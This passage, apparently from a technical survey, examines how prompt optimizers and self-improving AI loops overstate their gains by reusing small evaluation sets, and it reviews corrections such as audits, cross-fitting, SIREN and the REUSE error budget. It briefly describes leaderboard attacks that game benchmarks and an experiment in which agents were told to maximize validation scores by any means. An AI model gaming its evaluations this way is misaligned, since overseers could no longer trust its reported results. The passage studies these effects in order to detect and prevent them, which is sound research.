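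Lock-in also keeps out bad challengers, so its net effect is uncertain. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the reused set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loops rejected many real improvements. But nearly all of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within the noise of the held-out measurement. The share with larger held-out improvements fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that beat the incumbent on the reused set.

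Hu and Tang tested one obvious remedy, drawing a new selection set every round, and the held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. The loop accepted twice as many changes, and 39% of them were harmful, up from 25%. The test covered one setting with three runs per version, which is weak evidence, but the result makes sense when most proposals are bad, because each new comparison gives another bad rewrite a chance to be accepted by luck.

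### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang first ran exploratory experiments, then fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan and tested them in new runs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and each model rewrote its own one-sentence instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K (solving school maths problems).

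In each of 20 rounds, the loop gave the model the current instruction and four of its failures, and the model generated four rewrites. The loop scored the rewrites on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which it reused in every round. The failures came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation. Another 600 items served as the held-out set. Every version of the loop ran with eight random seeds.

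The finding that most rewrites after the first round were harmful comes from the exploratory runs and was not pre-registered. The pre-registered results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Task and model size | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
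| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The study's most reliable finding is that the larger selection set reduced inflation in all four settings. The reduction was statistically significant in three and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

Larger selection sets led to larger held-out gains on TREC for both models, but to no detectable increase on GSM8K. This is probably because TREC had large improvements to find, while no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K. More selection items can only help an optimizer recognize improvements that are available, and they required 16 times as many evaluations.

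A third hypothesis was that greedy acceptance with 16 items would make the Banking77 prompt worse, as it had in the exploratory runs. That result didn't replicate. The prompts ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, a difference well within the noise, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points.

The last two hypotheses were that stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance over whole runs with 16 items. The first rule was a Bayes threshold calibrated on pilot runs. The second, select-then-confirm, chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. On average, the Bayes threshold did 2.1 points worse than greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm did 1.6 points worse, but neither difference was significant. The 95% interval for the Bayes threshold ran from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so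 any benefit is probably small. McNemar's test at the 5% level accepted only three changes in 32 runs with 16 items, and it missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of the available gain on TREC.

These rules had looked better in an exploratory replay of single decisions, each using fresh items. In that replay, greedy decisions with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the Bayes threshold raised it by 0.28. Lock-in could explain the difference, because a lucky incumbent may already act as a threshold, and a second threshold would then mostly reject real improvements. Hu and Tang consider this possible but did not isolate the cause. The result is a reason for caution about the previous section's calculations for fresh tickets, which don't carry over to a small selection set that the optimizer reuses for 20 rounds.

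### A newer model, GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang ran their remaining experiments outside the pre-registered study, following written plans that they partly changed as they went. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B as both proposer and task model, the loop gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, whatever the size of the selection set. The first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the other 19 rounds added nothing on average. Only 7% of later rewrites on TREC and 20% on Banking77 improved on the incumbent.

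They then restarted the loop from a competent instruction, which is closer to the situation of a company that already has a working prompt. They also measured GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. The table compares the gain on the selection set with the gain on 600 held-out items.

| Search | Task | Measured / held-out gain, 16 items | Measured / held-out gain, 256 items |
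|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent prompt | TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent prompt | Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |
| GEPA, 1,000 scoring calls | TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, 1,000 scoring calls | Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, 1,000 scoring calls | GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| GEPA from its own best program | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
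| GEPA from its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, 24 trials | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, 24 trials | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

The figures for GEPA concern the validation scores that it uses to choose a program. They don't contradict the gains in the GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

A small validation set didn't reduce GEPA's real gains, because it left more of the budget for search. At 1,000 calls, GEPA had called the proposer about ten times as often with 16 validation items as with 256. MIPROv2 tried nearly the same instructions with both set sizes, so the larger set could only improve the choice among them. On TREC, the larger set about doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain and did better with all five seeds.

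With GEPA on TREC and 16 validation items, the held-out gain was 17.5 points after 1,000 calls and 18.5 after 2,250. By then the gain on the validation items had reached 45 points. Someone watching the validation score would have had good reason to continue, even though the last 1,250 calls had added only about one point to the held-out gain.

The best-of-K formula tracked how GEPA's overstatement changed with the number of items and the length of the search, but usually underestimated it. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. One reason is that GEPA's pool has already been selected using the validation set.

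### Auditing the final gain

The simplest correction is an *audit*, which scores the starting and final prompts on items not used in the search. Hu and Tang tested audits of several sizes on their finished runs and compared each estimate with the gain on 300 other held-out items. They also tested *shrinkage*, which multiplies each winner's lead over its round's average by the loop's estimate of $h^2$ and needs no further evaluations. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, in points.

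| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias, 16 selection items | Typical error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

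An audit with 64 items takes a tenth as much scoring as the loop with 16 selection items does on rewrites. It removes the bias and cuts the typical error by almost two thirds, but the remaining error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. Ordinary sampling noise would produce an error of this size. In the ticket example, 64 tickets give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.20/64}$, or 5.6 points. That is small enough to confirm a gain of 15 points but too large to distinguish a gain of 4 points from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 500 tickets.

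With 256 selection items, the loop's own scores had a smaller typical error than the 64-item audit, despite their 1.8-point bias. A company with a large selection set therefore needs an audit of at least comparable size to learn anything new.

Shrinkage removes the bias only on average across tasks. In greedy runs with 16 items, its estimates for individual settings ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. It can correct for differences in luck between challengers in the same round, but not for luck the incumbent has accumulated over many rounds.

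An audit also inherits the evaluator's bias. Chen and colleagues write the development judge's bias for a version as *b* and the share of that bias in the audit as λ. The audit then misstates the gain by

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[b(\text{final version}) - b(\text{starting version})].$$

If the same judge scores both, λ is 1 and new items don't help. A different model may share the bias, as members of a judge panel can. Estimating λ therefore requires a reference with unrelated errors, such as a fixed set of human labels.

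Many studies lack even a clean set of items, meaning tasks that no selection step has used. Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement (AI systems that get better at improving themselves). By their count, 60% evaluated the result on clean tasks. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the share was 45%.

### Chance baselines and cross-fitting

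A user who has scored many finished prompts on one test set can calculate how large the best gain would be by luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for prompts meant to raise accuracy on a classifier's worst-performing group. They drew 4,000 random resamples of the test items and recalculated every prompt's gain in each. They then subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its recalculated gains, which makes all the prompts equal to the starting prompt on average. The largest remaining value in each resample is a gain due to luck, and the mean of these values is the *chance baseline*. Using the same resampled items for every prompt preserves the errors that the prompts share.

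On CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points for the worst group, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would typically produce. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 points typically expected from chance. Chance alone would produce a gain that large only 1.4% of the time.

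Reporting the worst group's accuracy adds another selection. This roughly tripled the chance baseline compared with whole-test accuracy, because each group contains fewer items and the worst group can change. It can also understate progress. In a test of toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the reported gain was only 2.4 points because German became the worst. Anyone optimizing for the worst group should also report the gain for the group that was worst at the start.

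Marchenko and Somov used *cross-fitting* to check whether the optimizers had found better prompts than the ones they returned. The *regret* of a search is the accuracy of the best candidate in its archive minus that of the candidate it returned. Choosing the best candidate and measuring its accuracy on the same items makes the regret look positive even if all candidates are equally accurate. Cross-fitting avoids this by choosing the best candidate on one half of the test items and comparing it with the returned candidate on the other half. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results would use all the items.

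In a pre-registered plan, they predicted a regret of at least 2 points on the six-language test and a significantly better candidate in at least one of 12 runs. The regret was −0.1 points, and they found no significantly better candidate in any run. The study could rule out regrets above 1.1 points, but not smaller ones. Choosing the final candidate more carefully would therefore have improved the results of these searches only a little, and any further improvement would have had to come from new candidates.

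Hu and Tang did not apply this correction to their regret figures. With 16 validation items on TREC, the best program they checked scored 4.9 points higher than the one GEPA returned, but they used the same 600 items to choose that best program and to measure it. Under the noise assumptions of the ticket example, picking the best of 12 equally good programs on 600 items would produce about 2 points of apparent regret.

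Cross-fitting needs items that the search never used. If the proposer wrote its challengers in response to failures on a set of items, splitting that set afterwards won't remove the bias, because the challengers' scores will be inflated on both halves.

### SIREN

A single split into two halves gives a noisy answer that depends on where the split falls. SIREN, the method in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, averages over many splits and adds a confidence interval. It starts after the search has ended:

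1. The user freezes a shortlist of K candidates and scores all of them on a pool of items that the search never used.
2. SIREN randomly divides the pool into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. It gives each candidate a weight based on its score $s_k$ in the scoring part, $w_k = e^{s_k/\tau}/\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$.
4. It uses these weights to average the candidates' scores in the held-out part.
5. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.

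To compute the confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each item contributed to the final figure, both directly through the held-out scores and indirectly through the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and measures how much the result varies. The interval therefore accounts for the uncertainty in the selection without rerunning the search. The guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, not what another run of the optimizer would find.

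The setting τ determines what the figure means. Zhang and colleagues use τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. For the earlier pool of eight ticket prompts with accuracies from 66% to 74%, the best prompt would get a weight of 13.2% and each of the worst 12.2%. SIREN would report about 68.6%, nearly the pool's average. This is a fair estimate for a company that picks prompts at random with those weights, but the ticket company would deploy its best prompt and want to know that prompt's accuracy.

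The difference affects how to read the paper's main comparison, which used 11 open models on maths and law questions. The best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. However, the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The experiments therefore show little accuracy advantage for SIREN when the evaluation pool is separate from the search.

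A smaller τ would bring the weights closer to the company's actual choice, but the intervals become less reliable if selection is abrupt and candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time with a hard choice of the winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with soft weights. SIREN is most useful for comparing optimizers or budgets, where the interval should account for the whole selection procedure. An ordinary audit is a more direct way to evaluate one prompt that the company has already chosen.

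### Measuring the null

Formulas for estimating chance gains depend on assumptions about noise. Alternatively, you can apply the same procedure to a system that can't have improved and measure the gain that appears. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for models that train on their own answers. Training changes those models' weights rather than their prompts, but the statistical problem is similar.

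One measure counts a maths problem as newly reachable if the model never solved it in 128 attempts before training but solved it at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. A frozen model, evaluated twice with no training in between, "reached" 7 of 25 previously unsolved problems (28%). Each of the seven had only one correct answer, a lucky one, so requiring two seemed to fix the measure, and in that comparison it reduced the frozen model's rate to zero.

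This zero was also due to chance. The study evaluated the untrained model eleven times, which gives 110 before-and-after pairs. Across all of them, the stricter measure gave a false rate of 5.8%. One self-trained model had scored 4.8%, which looks like progress compared with zero but is below that false rate. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated false rate could fall anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. It took nine evaluations to get an estimate reliably within 2 points of the figure from all eleven.

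Xu and colleagues needed no extra runs to get these evaluations, because every training run began by evaluating the untrained model. Prompt optimizers likewise score the starting prompt in every run. The spread of those scores shows how much the measurement varies, but not how much selecting the best of many challengers inflates the result. To measure that inflation, Chen and colleagues suggest running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help. One such run takes about as much compute as the search itself and gives only one sample of the gain due to chance. Marchenko and Somov's resampling method needs no new calls, so it is more practical when every candidate's score on each item is available.

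### When an audit set becomes a selection set

An audit is unbiased only if its result doesn't influence which prompt the company keeps. Suppose the company runs ten searches that produce equally good prompts, audits all ten on the same 64 tickets and deploys the one with the highest score. If the errors specific to each prompt have a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported gain will be about 6 points too high. As Chen and colleagues point out, each time users reuse a benchmark to choose a version, they add another draw to the set from which they take the maximum.

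Using the audit to decide whether to continue can also inflate the reported gain. Suppose the company resumes the search whenever an audit shows a gain of less than 5 points. A prompt with no real gain passes a 64-ticket audit about one time in six. Over five rounds of searching and auditing such prompts, the chance of at least one pass is about 60%, even with new tickets each time. The company would then stop and report a gain that was due to chance.

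Information can also leak when an engineer reads the audit failures and adds a rule to the prompt, or passes the failures to the proposer. The next version will then fit those tickets better than others.

The company should therefore decide before the search starts when it will run the audit, and treat the result as final. If the result is disappointing and the search resumes, the company can add the old audit tickets to the selection set, but it will need unused tickets for the next report. A company with few labelled tickets can't do this often, and will have to limit how much each look at the data reveals.

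## Reusing one evaluation set over many rounds

A search can safely reuse one selection set in every round if the proposer receives very little information about the set and the acceptance test accounts for the reuse.

### Three sources of false acceptance

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a search accepts challengers that are no better than the incumbent. The first is *within-round selection*, which means picking the best of several challengers. If eight such challengers each face a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about a third. The second is *repeated testing*, because false acceptances add up over the rounds even if each test has only a 5% error rate. The third is *adaptive dependence*, which arises when the proposer writes later challengers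 in response to earlier results on the same items.

The usual remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total allowed error probability by the number of tests. With eight challengers in each of 100 rounds, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/800, or about 0.00006. The error probabilities then sum to at most 5%, which accounts for both within-round selection and repeated testing.

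But the sum is only correct if each test keeps to its nominal level, which requires the challenger to be independent of chance results on these tickets. McNemar's test treats every discordant ticket as a fair coin toss. If the proposer has read the failures on the selection set and added a rule for each one, the challenger wins those tickets because the proposer wrote it to win them. The true chance of a false acceptance can then approach 100%, even at a nominal level of 0.00006.

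It takes very little feedback to cause this. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards. In a simple version, 101 challengers answer 2,000 yes-or-no questions at random, and the attacker learns only whether each one scored above 50%. The attacker then reverses the answers of those that scored below, so that each set of answers is right on about 50.9% of these questions. A final challenger that gives the majority answer of all 101 will score about 57%, although it would still score 50% on new questions. Its score is more than six standard errors above 50%, while a Bonferroni correction for 102 tests requires only 3.3.

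### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst query the same held-out data many times. For each query, Thresholdout calculates the score on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

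The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, which means that replacing one held-out item can change the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most $e^{2B/(\sigma n)}$, where σ is the noise rate. With 2,000 items, a budget of 10 and a noise rate of 1 point, this limit is about 2.7. The proposer can't tailor a challenger to the whole set because it can barely detect any single item.

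Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. The Ladder therefore publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points, a score that starts at 70% can rise at most 15 times, however many versions people submit. Blum and Hardt tested the method on real submissions to a machine-learning competition on Kaggle.

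Tracking only the best score greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Allouah and Duchi (2026) summarize the theory in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* The test set may have to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ if every one of k adaptive submissions must be scored accurately. If only the best score matters, it needs to grow in proportion to $\ln k$, the same rate as if all the submissions had been fixed in advance. A hundred times as many submissions multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten but adds only 4.6 to $\ln k$.

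### Counting the possible histories

Suppose the proposer can read a separate set of development tickets freely, but learns from the selection set only whether the search accepted each challenger. If everything else that could influence the proposer is fixed, including the development tickets and the random seed of its language model, the possible searches form a tree. The first challenger is fixed, and each later one depends only on which earlier challengers the search accepted. With one challenger a round, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible histories before round 10, and each determines the incumbent and the next challenger without reference to the selection tickets.

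Every comparison in this tree is therefore between two prompts that don't depend on which examples happened to be in the selection set, so McNemar's test is valid for each. The company doesn't know which branch the search will take, so it makes the error levels of all the comparisons in the tree sum to at most 5%. The chance that any of them would produce a false acceptance is then at most 5%. This guarantee covers the real search because it follows one path through the tree. More generally, a result chosen from a short list of possibilities can't fit the data too closely. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) traces this principle to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and related work.

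A ten-round search has 1,023 possible comparisons, so an equal division would give each a level of about 0.00005. This doesn't work for long searches, because 100 rounds have more than $10^{30}$ possible comparisons. Sun and colleagues divide the budget unequally in their method, REUSE. With K challengers a round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways to reach round t with p earlier acceptances. Each comparison in that round gets the level

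$$\delta_{t,p} = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{t(t+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)} \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The factor $1/[t(t+1)]$ divides α among the rounds, and its values (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) sum to 1 if the search never ends. The factor $1/[(p+1)(p+2)]$ does the same for the number of acceptances. The last factor divides each resulting share among the histories and the K challengers that follow each history. This last factor cancels when the levels are added over the whole tree, so the total is at most α.

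For α = 5% and one challenger a round, the level in round 10 with no earlier acceptance is

$$\delta_{10,0} = 0.05 \times \frac{1}{110} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.00023.$$

With two earlier acceptances, there are 36 possible histories, and the level is

$$\delta_{10,2} = 0.05 \times \frac{1}{110} \times \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{36} \approx 0.000001.$$

Acceptances increase the risk of overfitting the evaluation set because they multiply the number of possible histories of accept and reject decisions. A long run of rejections is a single history, so it gives the proposer almost no information about the tickets in the set.

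REUSE spends half of each level on the acceptance test and the other half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is then approximately

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2q\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where q is the share of discordant items. The table applies this to the ticket example, with q = 20%.

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Error level | Detectable gain, 2,000 tickets | Detectable gain, 10,000 tickets |
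|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00023 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000001 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0000025 | 5.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 5 | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 8.3 points | 3.7 points |

The detectable gain rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the level. Testing eight challengers a round instead of one would raise the detectable gain in round 10 from 5.4 points to 6.4. The company can avoid this increase by choosing the best of the eight on development tickets and testing only that one, which keeps K at 1.

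Dividing the budget more cleverly can't avoid most of this increase in required evidence. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow at a similar rate. If it grows much more slowly, some proposer that sees only the decisions will almost certainly force a false acceptance.

### When to stop reusing the set

The company should get new tickets or stop once the detectable gain exceeds any gain the proposer could plausibly deliver. On 2,000 reused tickets, a challenger that is 4 points better would pass the test about 93% of the time in round 1. In round 10, it would pass about 60% of the time if the search had accepted no earlier challengers, but only 17% if it had accepted two. The proposer may still be writing better prompts at that point, but the company can no longer confirm most of them with this selection set.

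This rule doesn't depend on lucky or unlucky streaks, as a survival count does, and the company can work out most of it before the search begins. With 100 tickets, the detectable gain is already about 14 points in the first round, so a search for 4-point improvements can't work under this guarantee. Detecting 1-point improvements in round 10 after two acceptances would take about 58,000 tickets. The company can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee, because the budget covers every round of every history.

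The guarantee holds only if decisions are the only information released from the selection set. An optimizer that includes the selection score in the proposer's instructions violates this condition, and many current optimizers would need a separate development set to meet it.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on configuring a classifier that predicts forest cover from map data. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the type of model, its settings or its inputs. Every method reused one selection set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. They used another 50,000 held-out examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement, and ran each method 30 times with each selection set size.

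| Acceptance rule | Final gain, 2,000 items | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain, 10,000 items | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 points | 14.2 | 71 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 points | 8.1 | 3 |
| McNemar's test with Bonferroni | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 points | 6.5 | 0 |
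| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 points | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE made no false acceptances, as intended. But greedy acceptance reached almost the same final accuracy, although 19% of its acceptances on 2,000 items were false, and the worst of these lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points. With 2,000 items, greedy acceptance rejects most seriously harmful changes, so the harmful ones it accepts do little damage, and later improvements make up for them. Someone who only wants an accurate classifier gains almost nothing from REUSE here. It is more useful to someone who has to justify every change, for example in a product where each new version needs approval.

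REUSE also benefited from 20,000 development examples. It tested a challenger on the selection set only after a clear improvement on the development set, and in a separate batch of ten runs it used the selection set about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues instead tested one challenger in every round, REUSE accepted an average of only 1.0 changes per run on 2,000 items. A company with 22,000 labelled tickets could also avoid much of the problem by using most of them as its selection set.

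The experiment shows little sign of adaptive dependence. The Bonferroni rule does not correct for this dependence, and its proposer had access to the selection scores, yet none of the rule's 232 acceptances across the two set sizes was false. Greedy acceptance overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points on 2,000 items and 0.15 points on 10,000.

REUSE can also compute a guaranteed minimum gain without a held-out set, by comparing the final version with the starting version. This minimum averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 items and 5.3 points with 10,000, and it was below the gain on held-out data in all 60 runs. The figure is conservative, but a company with no tickets left for an audit could still publish it.

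### Research agents that barely overfit

Researchers have reused the same machine-learning benchmarks for years. In theory, this can cause severe overfitting, but studies with new test sets have found that most of the progress was real. Bertran and colleagues suspected the reason was that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for information about particular test items.

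In one experiment, agents based on Claude Opus wrote and improved training code for eight tasks, from census data to image classification and language modelling. The agents saw a validation score after every attempt, for up to several hundred attempts. Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks.

A second agent then summarized each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. It came within 5% of the original validation result, or exceeded it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty summary, the fresh agent did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

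In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far. This one-bit feedback worked at least as well as full scores on all eight tasks. It also makes the histories countable. For the jth improvement among at most T attempts, there are $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ histories, since the first attempt always counts as an improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every improved version is within

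$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, where the $\delta_j$ sum to at most δ. For 50 attempts and 5,000 items, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. A tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the observed differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points. This is a weaker promise than that of REUSE. It limits the error in each version's accuracy but allows some of the accepted changes to be worthless.

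The 32-token summaries don't provide a similarly useful guarantee. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many possible summaries that the corresponding margin on 5,000 items is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because real summaries use a small part of the possible language. The evidence for their explanation is that the strategies survived compression and overfitted ones did not.

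To produce overfitted strategies, they gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. At 38 of the 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. New agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

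This makes compression a promising check for overfitting, but the test was easy because the agents trained directly on the validation data, which is much cruder than gradually adapting to scores. A prompt optimizer could use a similar check by having a fresh model rewrite the winning prompt from a short summary. A large drop in score on the selection set would suggest that the original contained rules for particular tickets, though the summary could also have left out something useful.

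### Size of the set and richness of the feedback

These results seem to conflict with the large inflation in small prompt searches, but the sets were very different in size.

| Study | Reused items | What the proposer learned from them | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang | 16 | Decisions only | 13 to 20 points of inflation |
| Hu and Tang | 256 | Decisions only | 1 to 5 points of inflation |
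| Sun and colleagues, greedy | 2,000 | Scores | Gain overstated by 0.4 points |
| Bertran and colleagues, normal runs | 5,000 or more | Scores | Almost none |
| Bertran and colleagues, induced overfitting | 200 or more | The items themselves | Gap above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |

The proposer in Hu and Tang's loops never saw the selection items or their scores, but the inflation on 16 items was still severe, because selection and repeated testing are enough to cause it. Hiding the scores therefore can't make a tiny selection set reliable. Showing the proposer the items makes the problem worse. In a stress test in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), an agent used the same 20 questions to propose and select changes. Greedy acceptance raised the average validation score by 24 points, but the gain on 100 test questions did not match.

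A small set can still be useful if the available improvements are large. In *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), coding agents collected written lessons over about 1,000 programming tasks. The system, VALVE, kept new lessons only if they raised the success rate on 50 reused tasks by at least 2 points. The average gain on held-out tasks was 14.9 points, compared with 0.9 when the agents kept every lesson. For one model and one code repository, the final success rate rose from 80% with no check to 85% with 10 validation tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. The check increased the running time from 51 to 122 hours per run.

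Li and colleagues derive a guarantee from a similar count of histories, but it is weak for a set this small. With their assumed variance, 100 proposals and an error probability of 5%, even the first accepted update could make the agent about 12 points worse without violating the guarantee. The held-out results are much better evidence that the check works.

On large sets, how detailed the feedback is matters more. Allouah and Duchi study benchmarks that report several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks. Few submissions set a new record on a single overall score, but with several criteria, many more are the best under some weighting, and each reveals more about the test items. A number of criteria proportional to $\ln k$ is enough to remove the Ladder's advantage, and beyond that the test set again has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$.

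Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the problem with an attack on four language-model benchmarks. They generated thousands of random rules, each assigning every question to one of two models, and combined the promising rules by majority vote into a final rule. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final rule falsely came first in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard showed the task-by-task results of every rule that no earlier rule had matched or beaten on all tasks. Ordinary optimizers make far fewer attempts and don't try to exploit the benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development has this problem. But their result is a reason for caution with optimizers such as MO-CAPO that keep several incumbents with different trade-offs.

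Showing the proposer an overall score is probably harmless in a prompt search with a few dozen rounds and several thousand selection items. With a few hundred items or fewer, the company should keep the selection items away from the proposer, use a strict acceptance test and distrust the final selection score. The full REUSE budget is worthwhile when a false acceptance would have serious consequences and the set is large enough to detect the expected gains.

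### What fresh items cost

Fresh items remove adaptive dependence, so the company no longer has to count histories. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides its error budget only among the challengers and the metrics. This split is valid as long as the user freezes each challenger before collecting the items to test it on.

The next table compares the ticket company's costs. It assumes one challenger per round, at least an 80% chance of accepting a 4-point improvement, and a 5% total risk of false acceptance. The reused set is large enough for the last round, assuming two earlier acceptances in the 10-round search and eight in the 100-round search. The classifier runs include the incumbent's, whose results the company can store if it reuses the tickets.

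| Method | Tickets, 10 rounds | Classifier runs, 10 rounds | Tickets, 100 rounds | Classifier runs, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reused set with REUSE | 4,100 | 45,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| Fresh tickets, McNemar's test | 14,500 | 29,000 | 212,000 | 424,000 |
| Fresh tickets, betting test (average) | 2,900 | 5,800 | 34,000 | 68,000 |

In a short search, the betting test on fresh tickets needs fewer labelled tickets and fewer runs than reuse. In a long search, reuse needs about a third as many labelled tickets as the betting test but 18 times as many runs. Reuse therefore makes sense when labels are expensive, runs are cheap and the search is long. The figures for the betting test again assume a bet that suits the true gain.

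Fresh tickets also require a strict acceptance rule, since Hu and Tang's greedy loop gained less with a new set every round.

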